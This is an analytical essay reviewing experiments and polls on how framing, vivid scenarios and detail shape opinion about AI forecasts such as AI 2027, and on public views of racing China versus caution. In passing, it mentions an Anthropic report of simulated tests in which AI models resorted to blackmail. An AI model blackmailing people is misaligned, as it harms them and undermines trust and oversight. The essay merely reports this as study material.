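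The metaphor probably does have an effect, but one of about 4 to 8 points rather than the original 18. In the 2015 experiment with two options, Republicans and Democrats differed by 22 points, almost three times as much as the two metaphor groups, although Thibodeau and Boroditsky had written in 2011 that metaphors could affect opinion more than party does. Work that pools many experiments, including *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019), also suggests that the effects are small and vary considerably between cases.

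### Trusted speakers, rival frames and time

In politics, people usually know who is speaking, often hear the other side, and have time to forget, each of which limits how much a frame influences them.

James Druckman tested the first limit in *On the Limits of Framing Effects* (2001). Participants read a statement about government help for the poor that stressed either humanitarian concerns or public spending. The framing moved their opinions when Druckman attributed the statement to Colin Powell, a widely respected general, but not when he attributed the same statement to Jerry Springer, the host of a rowdy talk show. He found the same pattern with articles about a Ku Klux Klan rally attributed to the New York Times or to the National Enquirer, a tabloid.

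Readers of AI forecasts may respond in the same way. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI, and the *AI 2027* team emphasised its forecasting record. Such credentials should make the framing more effective among readers who respect them, but have little effect on readers who think AI companies exaggerate. This response may be rational, because a knowledgeable author's choice of what to stress is itself some evidence about what matters.

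Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault tested competing frames in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004). For example, when the question was whether an extremist group should be allowed to hold a rally, people heard the case for free speech, the case for public safety, or both. Those who heard only one side tended to move towards it, while those who heard both mostly took the side that matched the values they already held. Dennis Chong and Druckman found in 2007 that a strong argument beat a weak one even when people heard the weak one more often.

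Framing effects can also fade. In a 2003 study by Druckman and Kjersten Nelson, newspaper articles about campaign finance changed people's opinions, but the effect had disappeared ten days later. Talking with people who had read the opposite frame also removed the effect, but talking only with people who had read the same frame did not. Chong and Druckman (2010) gave people opposing frames at different times. Most participants sided with the frame they had read last, but those who had formed a firm opinion while reading the first tended to keep that opinion.

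Amsalem and Zoizner's medium-sized pooled effect on attitudes was mostly measured soon after people read a short text. A medium effect is conventionally about half a standard deviation. If it lasted, that would be a substantial change of opinion, moving a person from the middle of the original group to a position more favourable than about 69% of it.

Real campaign messages can have smaller effects, as experiments on political advertising show. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) pooled 59 experiments on 49 advertisements with about 34,000 people. On average, an advertisement moved a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and voting intentions by less than one percentage point. But most viewers of these advertisements already had opinions about the candidates, whereas many people who read an AI scenario have hardly thought about the subject.

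### Imagining an outcome makes it seem likelier

Unlike a metaphor, a scenario requires readers to picture a future in some detail. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll (1978) asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning then thought a Carter victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did, though neither group had learned anything new about the candidates. Carroll's explanation was that people judge how likely an event is by how easily it comes to mind, and that imagining an outcome makes it come to mind more easily.

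Imagining something can also influence what people do. Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter (1982) sent researchers door to door in Tempe, Arizona, where cable television was about to become available. Some residents heard about its benefits, and others heard much the same information but were asked to imagine themselves enjoying it. About 20% of the first group later subscribed, and 47% of the second. This is an unusually large effect on behaviour, but subscribing to cable is easy, cheap and reversible, unlike changing career or supporting a treaty.

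Asking people to imagine something can also make it seem less likely to them. In 1985 Steven Sherman, Cialdini and others told students that a disease, which the researchers had invented, was spreading on their campus. Students who imagined having familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who tried to imagine vague ones, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to. An author who wants readers to take a strange danger seriously therefore has reason to make it concrete, and *AI 2027* does this with named companies, leaked memos and a committee vote.

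Derek Koehler reviewed this research in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). He argued that to explain or imagine an outcome, people must temporarily assume it is true. They then interpret the evidence in that light, look for more that fits, and struggle to return to a neutral position. The best-supported remedy is to explain a different outcome as well. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found in 1995 that the alternative doesn't have to be the opposite outcome, but people must find it plausible.

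Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 paper contains a related experiment on decisions that depend on earlier events. Participants considered a two-stage game that had a 75% chance of ending after the first stage with no prize. Before the game began, they had to choose whether reaching the second stage would get them $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $45, and 74% chose the $30. Another group chose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, which are the same overall odds, but only 42% chose the $30. The first group seems to have ignored the first stage and treated the $30 as certain.

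Scenarios put readers in a similar position. By the time they reach the vote in *AI 2027*, they have accepted the spying, the secret project and the two-month lead, and they consider what the committee should do as though these things had happened. This is a sensible way to prepare for the vote, but a poor way to decide how to divide effort between preparing for it and preparing for futures in which it never takes place.

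### Why detail makes a story persuasive

Adding an event to a story makes the whole story less likely, or at best leaves its probability unchanged. Suppose a scenario has five steps: a company automates its programming, then its research, then a rival steals the system, then the government steps in, and finally the two countries sign a treaty. If each step is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that every step so far has happened falls from 80% after the first to 64%, 51%, 41% and finally 33%.

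People often intuitively judge a detailed description more likely than a general one that includes it. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had been concerned about discrimination as a student. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% of students chose the second, which can't be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy.

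Critics have argued that people may read "bank teller" as "bank teller who isn't a feminist" when it appears next to "feminist bank teller". The error is also less common when people think in numbers of cases. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, about 65% of people made it when they estimated percentages of men with heart disease, but only 25% did when they estimated how many men out of 100.

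The most relevant experiment avoids the first objection because nobody saw both versions. At a 1982 forecasting conference in Istanbul, 115 professional analysts were divided into two groups and asked to estimate a probability for the following year. One group estimated the chance of a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. The other estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension. The second group's average estimate was 0.47%, more than three times the first group's 0.14% for a suspension from any cause. The invasion made the story easier to believe by giving a reason for the suspension.

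A scenario's ending can be more likely than the full story, because other paths can lead to it. Suppose the five-step scenario, which has a 33% chance of happening in full, ends in a treaty. If there is a 20% chance of a treaty when the scenario fails at any step, the total chance of a treaty is 33% plus 20% of the remaining 67%, or about 46%. The five-step path could also be the most likely single path and still probably not happen. Authors who publish one detailed path can reasonably say both things about it, but they need to give readers a separate probability for the outcome.

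### Do several scenarios correct the bias?

Imagining several futures is the obvious correction if imagining one makes it seem too likely, but the experiments suggest that this has its own problem. The correction is much of the case for sets of scenarios like the five that the British government published.

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock describes taking specialists on Canada and Japan through scenarios for those countries' futures. Each scenario made its own outcome seem more plausible, but the specialists did not lower their estimates for the other outcomes enough to compensate, so their probabilities for outcomes that could not all happen added up to more than one. The open-minded experts, whom Tetlock called foxes, were usually the better forecasters, but they were more prone to this error than the hedgehogs, who explained everything with one big idea. This was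 because the foxes saw some merit in nearly all the scenarios, while the hedgehogs rejected those that didn't fit their idea.

In an invented example, a specialist first gives a country a 30% chance of breaking up and a 70% chance of holding together. After working through vivid scenarios for each outcome, the specialist gives them 45% and 75%, a total of 120%. Dividing each by 1.2 brings the total back to 100%, with 37.5% for breaking up and 62.5% for holding together. The specialist's estimate for a break-up is still a quarter higher than at the start, although they have learned nothing new about the country.

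Scenario planning, in which managers work through several futures before making a decision, seems to do better at other tasks. In *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (2013), Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found that students who completed a full scenario-planning process were less influenced by whether a decision was framed as a gain or a loss. This suggests that working with several futures can weaken a frame set by somebody else. But the students did the planning themselves, and people who only read finished scenarios may benefit less.

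Shardul Phadnis, Chris Caplice and colleagues (2015) ran field experiments in workshops on the future of American freight transport, where specialists judged long-term investments before and after considering how each would perform in different scenarios. Using several scenarios did not reliably make the specialists less confident, although many advocates of scenario planning expect it to cure overconfidence. The specialists judged an investment more favourably if it did well in the scenario they had just considered, and less favourably if it did badly. After several scenarios, more of them preferred investments that they could adapt later.

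Those results support the British exercise's use of scenarios fairly well, since it aims to find policies that hold up in different futures. They give less support to using scenarios to predict which future is coming. They also suggest that a single scenario has a predictable effect on policy, because specialists come to favour whatever performs well in it. Officials who tested their plans only against *AI 2027* would probably come to favour those that suit a fast, secret, two-country race.

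### From a short experiment to a hundred pages

Framing could affect an expert who spends a weekend reading *Situational Awareness* less or more than it affects a student answering a questionnaire. The effect could be weaker because the expert knows more, has probably met the main counterarguments, and can check figures, or stronger because the expert chose to read the text, spends hours on it, and may well trust the author.

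The effects of single words probably carry over least to AI forecasts. A metaphor that shifts participants' views on crime in an invented city by a few points will have little influence on someone who has followed American and Chinese AI for years. Long documents also tend to describe the same risk in several ways, which weakens the effect of any one wording. The choice of reference point is more likely to matter, because an author can keep it the same for a hundred pages, and because it also influenced physicians and university staff in experiments.

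The evidence that framing fades is also hard to apply to AI forecasts. Participants in those experiments read an article they hadn't chosen and then returned to their usual activities. Someone who reads *AI 2027*, discusses it at work and plans around it is closer to the participants who formed a firm opinion early and kept it. The effects of stories may also last longer than those of arguments. Markus Appel and Tobias Richter (2007) gave people a fictional story containing false claims about the real world, and found that it influenced their beliefs more after two weeks than it had at first.

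The findings on imagination and detail are the most likely to apply to readers of AI scenarios. They held for professional forecasters and regional specialists, and a long scenario requires far more imagining than Carroll's election exercise. A reader who knows about the conjunction fallacy can multiply the probabilities of the steps, but only if the scenario includes them or the reader is willing to estimate them.

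Even so, the experiments can't measure how strongly a text affects people who choose to read it. Researchers assign participants to texts at random so that the groups start out alike, but people who finish a long essay about superintelligence often already found the idea plausible. Some of them will be too convinced already for their views to change much, while others will be unusually open to further persuasion.

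If Koehler is right, a scenario's writers are more exposed to its influence than its readers are. The *AI 2027* team worked out over many drafts how one event would lead to the next. They also wrote a second ending, which came close to the remedy that Hirt and Markman tested. But both endings share the same events up to the committee's vote, so writing the second gave the team little practice in imagining that those events would never happen.

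## Experiments with texts about AI

Several researchers have run randomised experiments of this kind with texts about AI. One experiment used a passage from *Situational Awareness*. The others used headlines, short news articles, packets of press coverage or campaign messages, and mostly tested members of the public who hadn't sought out the material.

### An excerpt from "Situational Awareness"

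*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience, about two-thirds of them academic researchers. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Participants rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed with nine statements, for example that AGI is too far away to worry about, or that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Each participant then read one of four short passages and rated the statements again.

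Field picked the excerpt from Aschenbrenner's series as an example of a vivid, emotional scenario. In the second passage, Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, summarizes fears about alignment. The third was a well-known warning by Bill Joy, mostly about technologies other than AI. The fourth, a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI, was the baseline because it mentions neither AGI nor extinction.

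The experts' opinions barely changed. After reading, they were slightly more inclined to say that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but the change was small enough to be due to chance. Field also detected no difference between the effects of the four passages, although readers found Russell's the most convincing.

Field suggests that experts hold settled worldviews that a short text doesn't shift. That may be true, but the sample is too small to show it. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each passage. If the changes in people's answers had a standard deviation of 0.8 points (an invented but plausible figure), the difference between two groups of 22 would have a margin of error of nearly half a point in either direction. If the Aschenbrenner excerpt moved experts by 0.4 points more than the WIRED article did, a study of this size would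 then miss the effect about six times in ten.

The participants also spent less than five minutes on their passage, so the result is weak evidence about people who read the whole series. In written comments, two experts objected to extrapolating from a trend line, and one of them compared counting orders of magnitude to the inventor Ray Kurzweil's old forecasts. They were almost certainly responding to Aschenbrenner. More vivid writing would not have answered their objection, because it was to the argument.

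Field found much larger differences between people who already knew the research and people who didn't. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought people could always just turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field infers that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But nobody assigned these experts to learn about scalable oversight, and those who were already worried had more reason to read about it.

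### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics often argue that warnings of extinction from AI draw attention away from biased algorithms, misinformation and lost jobs, and that this benefits AI companies. Hoes and Gilardi tested whether such warnings distract individual readers in this way. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 3,000, 3,000 and 4,800 participants. All were American except for 1,500 British people in the second experiment.

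Hoes and Gilardi had participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about catastrophic risks from AI, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times so that the writing style would not vary with the topic.

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before collecting the data. With that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance at the usual 5% standard even if the headlines had no effect, so the researchers also applied a stricter standard that allows for this. The table shows the effects of the extinction headlines compared with no headlines, with an asterisk marking those that did not meet the stricter standard.

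| What participants rated | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | −0.42* | +0.11* |

Only the 0.42-point fall fits the critics' argument, and it narrowly missed the stricter standard. When Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question three weeks later with a larger sample, the effect was slightly positive, with a margin of error from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as the first one looks unlikely, at least among Americans. People continued to rate present harms as more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they read.

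Because the control group read nothing, the results combine the effect of reading about extinction with the effect of reading any five headlines about AI. That could be why the extinction headlines also made AI seem slightly more capable of causing present harms.

A more serious limitation is that the published test of distraction relies on separate ratings of each kind of harm, which can miss a change in their relative priority. Someone might score present harms at 7.5 and catastrophe at 4, then read about extinction and raise catastrophe to 5 while leaving present harms at 7.5. The measure in the table would show no distraction. But if they divided $100 in proportion to their concern, the share for present harms would fall from $65 to $60. The first two experiments did ask for some rankings, but the published test is based on the separate ratings. A survey also cannot show whether a government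 or foundation moved its staff and money, which is what many of the critics fear.

### Making people choose between messages

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tried to find out which messages about AI would make people most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 15 random sets of four messages and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set.

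Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children also did well. Messages about extinction came last overall and ranked worst or second-worst in most demographic groups, though they came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which looks for audiences likely to respond to messages about AI risk, and their paper openly aims to mobilise the public in favour of regulation. They take the risk of extinction seriously and propose talking about jobs and children as a better route to laws that would reduce it, so they had no obvious wish to see the extinction messages fail. However, the finding that campaigners need a new strategy suits a team that is recommending one.

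The method measures only relative appeal, because one message in every set has to come last. Without a group that read no message, it can't show whether the extinction messages would make people more or less willing to act, or have no effect. Participants were also predicting what would influence them, which people do badly. In Thibodeau and Boroditsky's crime experiment, only 3% said the metaphor had influenced their answer.

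Each theme also had only three messages, so one could shift its score a lot. One mental health message quoted an imagined user whose AI therapist had made them doubt what was real. People disliked it so much that without it, the theme's score would have risen to zero, meaning people picked its messages as best and worst about equally often. A few better or worse sentences about extinction might have changed that theme's score too.

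Still, the result is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's findings. Headlines about extinction made people think AI was somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe, but they continued to see present harms as more likely, and those are the harms people choose when asked what would make them act.

Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that *AI 2027* is less effective than it could be, because people underestimate exponential growth and so find its events unrealistic. They didn't test this. The messages they tested were about a sentence long, whereas the experiments on imagined scenarios suggest that a detailed story can make a strange event easier to believe.

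### An arms race in 2018

The Center for the Governance of AI (2019) tried out messages about a race with China six years before Aschenbrenner published his series. It used a survey of 2,000 American adults in 2018, all of whom read that analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning between the two countries. A control group read nothing more, and the others read one of three additional texts:

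- **Nationalism.** American leaders want to invest far more to stay ahead, and a leaked government memo compares China's programme to the Manhattan Project.
- **War risk.** The two countries may rush to deploy weapons they can't control, and Elon Musk warns that competition over AI is the most likely cause of a third world war.
- **Common humanity.** The same fears about weapons, word for word, followed by the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, and his hope that researchers could still use it for good.

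Participants then said how much they agreed with two policies. One was investing more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the race worse. The other was working hard to cooperate with China, even if the United States had to give up some of its advantages.

| Text added | Agree with military investment | Agree with cooperation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49% | 49% |
| Nationalism | 48% | 46% |
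| War risk | 46% | 50% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 51% |

*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the center's chapter on the experiment, reports that only the war-risk text made a detectable difference, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. That figure is the fall in the average score for agreement. The share of people who agreed fell by only about three percentage points. The center scored answers from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement, and gave people who answered "don't know" the overall average. Based on the answers published in *Appendix B*, the average score was about 0.61 in the control group and about 0.45 among people who read the war-risk text, which is 27% lower. About half of the difference came from a rise in disagreement, from 14% to 20% of people, and about half from a fall in strong agreement, from 23% to 18%.

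Even this effect may be a fluke. Three texts and two policies made six tests, and if the tests were independent, at least one would come out significant by luck about a quarter of the time. The common-humanity text contains the same paragraph about uncontrolled weapons, yet its readers' average score was 0.60, practically the same as the control group's. Perhaps Musk's reference to a world war made military spending look dangerous, while Hawking's hope reassured people.

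The nationalism text didn't raise support for military investment. But everyone in the experiment, including the control group, had already read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment could measure what each text added to the race narrative but not the effect of the narrative itself. The experiment also took place before most people had used a chatbot.

The participants mostly didn't see the two policies as alternatives. Those who supported military investment were hardly less likely to support cooperation (the correlation was −0.05). The center concluded that anyone warning about an arms race needs to explain that military investment could make cooperation less likely. The long documents do this. Aschenbrenner explains at length why he thinks a treaty has to wait until the United States has won, and *AI 2040* explains at length how a treaty could replace the race. A reader of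 either will find it much harder to support both policies.

### Human-like wording and a packet of warnings

All these experiments changed the content of what people read. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, instead tried to change only the wording. They studied language that describes AI as if it were human, which critics blame for exaggerated ideas of what AI can do.

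Between January and May 2026, the participants, Americans with no background in computer science, each read one of four packets of three articles, seven or eight pages in all. Two packets covered language models like ChatGPT, and two covered the systems that recommend films and products. One packet on each subject described the systems in human-like terms, and the other didn't. For example, one stated that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind the models.

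A fifth group read a packet on AI dangers, with excerpts from an overview of catastrophic risks, a New York Times article about AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and an Anthropic report on simulated tests in which AI models resorted to blackmail. Hou and colleagues excluded people who failed a reading test, which left 815 participants, 97 of them in the danger group.

They analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. One hypothesis was that a packet had no effect, and the other was that it had some effect, more likely small than large. A factor of 37 in favour of an effect means that the observed answers were 37 times as probable under the second hypothesis as under the first. It doesn't mean that the odds of an effect are 37 to 1, because those also depend on what one believed beforehand. Someone who started with even odds should now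 be about 97% sure, and someone who started at ten to one against should be about 79% sure. Hou and colleagues treat factors below three in either direction as inconclusive.

Human-like wording made little difference. With the two subjects combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. On whether AI is good or bad for society, the Bayes factor was about eight in favour of no effect. The researchers cite a 2024 experiment by Nanna Inie and others that also found no overall effect of human-like language on trust in AI products.

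But the strength of this evidence depends on how large an effect the researchers expected. On the five-point questions, they treated changes of around half a point as typical. When they repeated the analysis for each subject separately with an expected effect half that size, only five of the 17 results that had favoured no effect still passed the threshold of three. The experiment is decent evidence against an effect of half a point, but weak evidence against an effect of a tenth of a point. As Hou and colleagues point out, even a tiny effect could matter if people encounter such language every day for years.

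The danger packet lowered people's rating of AI's impact on society by 0.40 points on a five-point scale and their confidence in safety testing by 0.32. The Bayes factors in favour of a change were about 147,000 and 37, respectively. The packet had little or no effect on whom people held responsible when AI causes harm, or on whether they expected AI to replace human workers.

For these results, Hou and colleagues compared the danger group's answers before and after reading, without comparing them with another group's. People may answer differently the second time for other reasons. The questions about safety testing also changed between the two surveys, as did those about losing control of AI. The four neutral packets give a rough idea of what would have happened anyway:

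| Change after reading | Danger packet | Average of the neutral packets | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rating of AI's impact on society | −0.40 | +0.10 | −0.50 |
| Confidence in safety testing | −0.32 | +0.19 | −0.51 |
| Concern about losing control | −0.14 | −0.54 | +0.40 |

Concern about losing control appears to fall in every group, probably because the second survey asked about more extreme possibilities, such as people being unable to turn an AI off. Hou and colleagues found the danger group's result on this question inconclusive. However, concern fell much less in that group than in the others, so the packet may well have made people more worried. The difference shrinks to about 0.2 points if the comparison includes only the packets on language models. The comparisons in this table are simple subtractions without significance tests, but they suggest the danger packet had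 somewhat more influence than the published analysis shows.

After reading the danger packet, people also used slightly more human-like language in their own descriptions of a chatbot conversation. Hou and colleagues call this strong evidence, but they report a Bayes factor of 2.7, which is inconclusive by their own standard.

### Putting the reader in the story

In *AI 2027*, the important decisions happen in the White House and at OpenBrain, far from most readers' lives. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested stories that put the reader at the centre. The experiments used AI to write about subjects other than AI, so they are evidence about scenarios in general and not about AI policy.

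The system works in four steps:

1. The participant answers questions about their own life.
2. The system writes the beginning of an event as that person might experience it. In the first experiment, they learn that their appointment with a medical specialist is 14 months away because the government has cut grants for training specialists.
3. It predicts how the event would affect them and works out a plot, which the participant doesn't see.
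4. The participant continues the story, and whenever they pause the system suggests a few words that they can accept or ignore.

The first experiment, with 1,007 people, was about science funding, and the second, with 894, was about cyberattacks on satellites. Some participants wrote a personal story with the system. Others read a story by an expert on the same issue, or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

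Writing a personal story made the issue feel closer to people's own lives than reading the expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. The effects on policy attitudes varied far more. Attitudes on satellite security moved by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the expert's story and 0.67 compared with unrelated writing. For science funding, the corresponding effects were 0.16 and 0.10, and the 0.10 effect could have been due to chance.

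Familiarity may explain part of this. Among people who knew little about science funding, the personal story moved attitudes by 0.32 standard deviations more than the expert's story did. Among everyone else, the difference was close to zero. If AI scenarios work the same way, they will most influence people who have hardly thought about AI. But Ashkinaze and colleagues also changed their attitude questions between the two experiments, so the change of topic may not be the only reason the results differed.

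The expert's story about science funding also differed in content, describing a girl whose cancer was cured by a new treatment, while the personal stories described a long wait for a doctor. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from reading about a loss instead of a success, and some from writing instead of reading. The satellite experiment made a fairer comparison, since both groups dealt with how an attack would affect everyday life. Neither experiment measured whether the changes lasted or whether anyone acted on them.

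### Does substance matter more than wording?

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) describes an experiment in which changing a stated fact had the largest effect of all. AI researchers and members of the public imagined working at a technology company ten years from now and coming to believe that its largest AI model had subjective experience. Some read that the project had safeguards, some that it had none, and some read nothing about them. Support for the project was about one point higher on a five-point scale among those told it had safeguards than among those told it had none.

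Among the AI researchers, 56% supported the project when they read that it had safeguards, 54% when the text didn't mention safeguards, and 22% when they read that it had none. These researchers may have assumed that a company in that position would have safeguards, so only reading that it had none surprised them. Readers of AI scenarios may fill gaps similarly. Someone who reads about a government taking over AI development could assume that courts and legislators are supervising it because the author never mentions them.

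The Center for the Governance of AI tested the effect of wording in its 2018 survey by asking people whether "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" required careful management. According to *Appendix C*, the choice of words made no detectable difference.

Many of the experiments used five-point scales or a range of the same width, so a rough comparison is possible:

| What differed between the texts | What people rated | Difference in points |
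| --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards, or no safeguards | Support for an AI project | 1.0 |
| Warnings about AI, or neutral articles | AI's impact on society | 0.5 |
| Extinction headlines, or none | AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 0.25 to 0.28 |
| War-risk text, or none | Support for military investment | 0.17 |
| "AI", or "robots" | Need for careful management | 0.09 |
| Human-like wording, or plain wording | AI's impact on society | 0.03 |

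Texts that differed in content had larger effects than texts that differed only in wording. Hou and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their own packets. This is mildly reassuring, since learning about a new danger is a better reason to change one's mind than a change in wording.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, though. The danger packet gave people new facts, but it also included a quote from a famous scientist and a frightening story about blackmail, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Some questions also followed directly from the text. For example, people were asked whether they supported a project just after reading that it had no safeguards. By contrast, the choice between "AI" and "robots" has no obvious implication for policy, so there was little reason to expect it to change anyone's mind.

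The contest and treaty versions of an AI forecast give the same facts about the race but describe different dangers and remedies, so they differ partly in facts and partly in wording. The closest comparison in these experiments is between the war-risk and common-humanity texts, which share a paragraph but end with different quotations. Support for military investment differed between them by about 0.15 points. That would be a large effect for two sentences, but one comparison from 2018 isn't enough to establish that it's real.

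### Dates, inevitability and "AI 2027"

None of these experiments gave people *AI 2027*, varied the predicted date of AGI, or compared a text that calls AI progress inevitable with one that doesn't. The closest to a test of dates is another question from the 2018 survey, in which the Center for the Governance of AI asked people whether automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminate. Versions of the question specified a period of 10, 20 or 50 years, or no period. The answers differed by at most 0.15 points, which was within the range of chance. But participants weren't told that a particular technology would arrive within the period, so the result is weak evidence of how they would respond to a forecast of AGI in 2027.

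Researchers could test *AI 2027* itself without writing much new material. Its two endings share the same story up to the committee's vote, so researchers could randomly assign each participant one ending and then ask for their views on a pause, a treaty and a national project. To test the effect of the date, they could move every event ten years later and change nothing else.

The main obstacle is the number of people required. If the effect were 0.17 points, like that of the war-risk text, and answers had a standard deviation of 1.2, researchers would need nearly 800 readers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Field's study had about 22 readers for each passage. Hou and colleagues paid $16.50 per person for a task that included seven or eight pages of reading. At that rate, testing two versions of a short excerpt would cost about $26,000, and testing the full scenario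 would cost far more.

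## Opinion surveys on racing with China and on caution

Pollsters usually question people who haven't just read an essay or a news article about AI. Large majorities of Americans say the United States should lead the world in AI, and large majorities also say, sometimes in the same survey, that safety rules matter more than speed. The size of each majority depends heavily on which options the pollster offers.

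### How many Americans want to lead?

RAND, a nonprofit research institute that does much of its work for the American government, surveyed 2,000 Americans in the spring of 2025. It asked them to rate, from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest), how important it was "that the United States be the world leader in AI development and use". RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% chose 6 or higher.

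Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43% of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 called it extremely or very important "for the U.S. to be the world's leader in developing artificial intelligence".

Most of that gap probably comes from which answers each organisation included in its figure. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) reports that another 34% called leadership somewhat important, which would bring the total to 77%. RAND's 72% includes people who chose 6 or 7, just above the middle of the scale. About 57% chose 8 or more, and 37% chose 10.

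Neither organisation mentioned any trade-off, so people could have chosen "very important" whether they thought leadership was worth almost any risk or wanted it only if it required no sacrifice.

### What caution costs in each question

Other pollsters asked people to choose between speed and caution, and several of them had an interest in the answer:

- Gallup worked with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, founded to strengthen American competitiveness in technology. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report the results from 2025.
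- Public First is a British research firm. The foreword to its report, Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *What does the public think about AI?*, is by the director of the Center for Data Innovation, who wants the United States to stay at the frontier and hopes that public support will follow.
- The AI Policy Institute favours government action on the risks of advanced AI. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) covers its survey of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026.
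- Change Research is a polling firm that works mainly for Democratic and progressive clients. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes its April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters.

| Source | Faster option | More cautious option | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vigers and Lall | Develop AI as quickly as possible, "even if it means reducing rules" | Keep safety rules, "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly" | 9% faster, 80% cautious |
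| AI Policy Institute | Focus on "helping American companies develop AI quickly" | "More actively review advanced AI models before release" | 19% faster, 69% cautious |
| Dupont and colleagues | Develop AI rapidly "to ensure it has the world's most powerful systems" | Develop AI responsibly, even if this means "letting other countries like China take the lead" | 43% faster, 35% cautious |
| Swartz | Looser rules | Stricter rules, even if this might give China the lead | A majority for caution |

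In Gallup's survey, almost everyone with an opinion favored caution even if it meant slower progress. When Public First asked about caution that would lead to China being ahead, more respondents chose the faster option. But Public First's wording was lopsided, since it gave a drawback for the cautious option and only a benefit for the faster one. A balanced version might have said that the United States should develop AI rapidly "even if this means releasing systems that nobody can fully control".

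Change Research's question also mentioned losing the lead to China, yet respondents still favored caution. The two surveys are hard to compare because Swartz gives neither the exact wording nor the percentages. The Change Research question presented a Chinese lead only as a possibility, and Americans had also become gloomier about AI in the two years between the surveys. Dahlkamp (2026) reports in *People around the world see a winner on AI* that the share telling Public First that AI would make society better fell from 39% in 2024 to 31% in 2026.

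The clearest evidence that mentioning China changes people's answers comes from America's New Majority Project, a Republican polling operation linked to former House speaker Newt Gingrich. By mid-2024 it had asked the same Americans twice whether they preferred limits on AI development or rapid development. At first, 66% preferred limits and 19% preferred rapid development. After considering the threat of China becoming the world leader, 50% preferred limits and 33% preferred rapid development.

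In its advice on using the data, the project said that the Chinese threat "can soften support for restrictions", though rapid development was still a minority position. Some of the shift may have come from asking people twice, because they may take a repeated question as a hint to reconsider. A control group that answered twice without hearing about China would have shown how much.

### Two majorities in one survey

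In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 69% preferred a focus on safety review to a focus on helping companies develop AI quickly. Asked to choose between two goals for AI policy, 71% of voters put keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and "maintaining America's strategic advantage" ahead of giving developers the freedom to innovate (*AI Toplines*, 2026).

Campaigners for a national AI project could quote the 71%, and campaigners for safety tests the 69%, but the answers don't conflict. The institute presented foreign competition as a reason to leave companies alone when it asked about safety review, and foreign enemies as a reason to restrict them when it asked about goals. It also combined two aims in one option, so respondents who wanted to keep AI from hostile governments also had to endorse strategic advantage.

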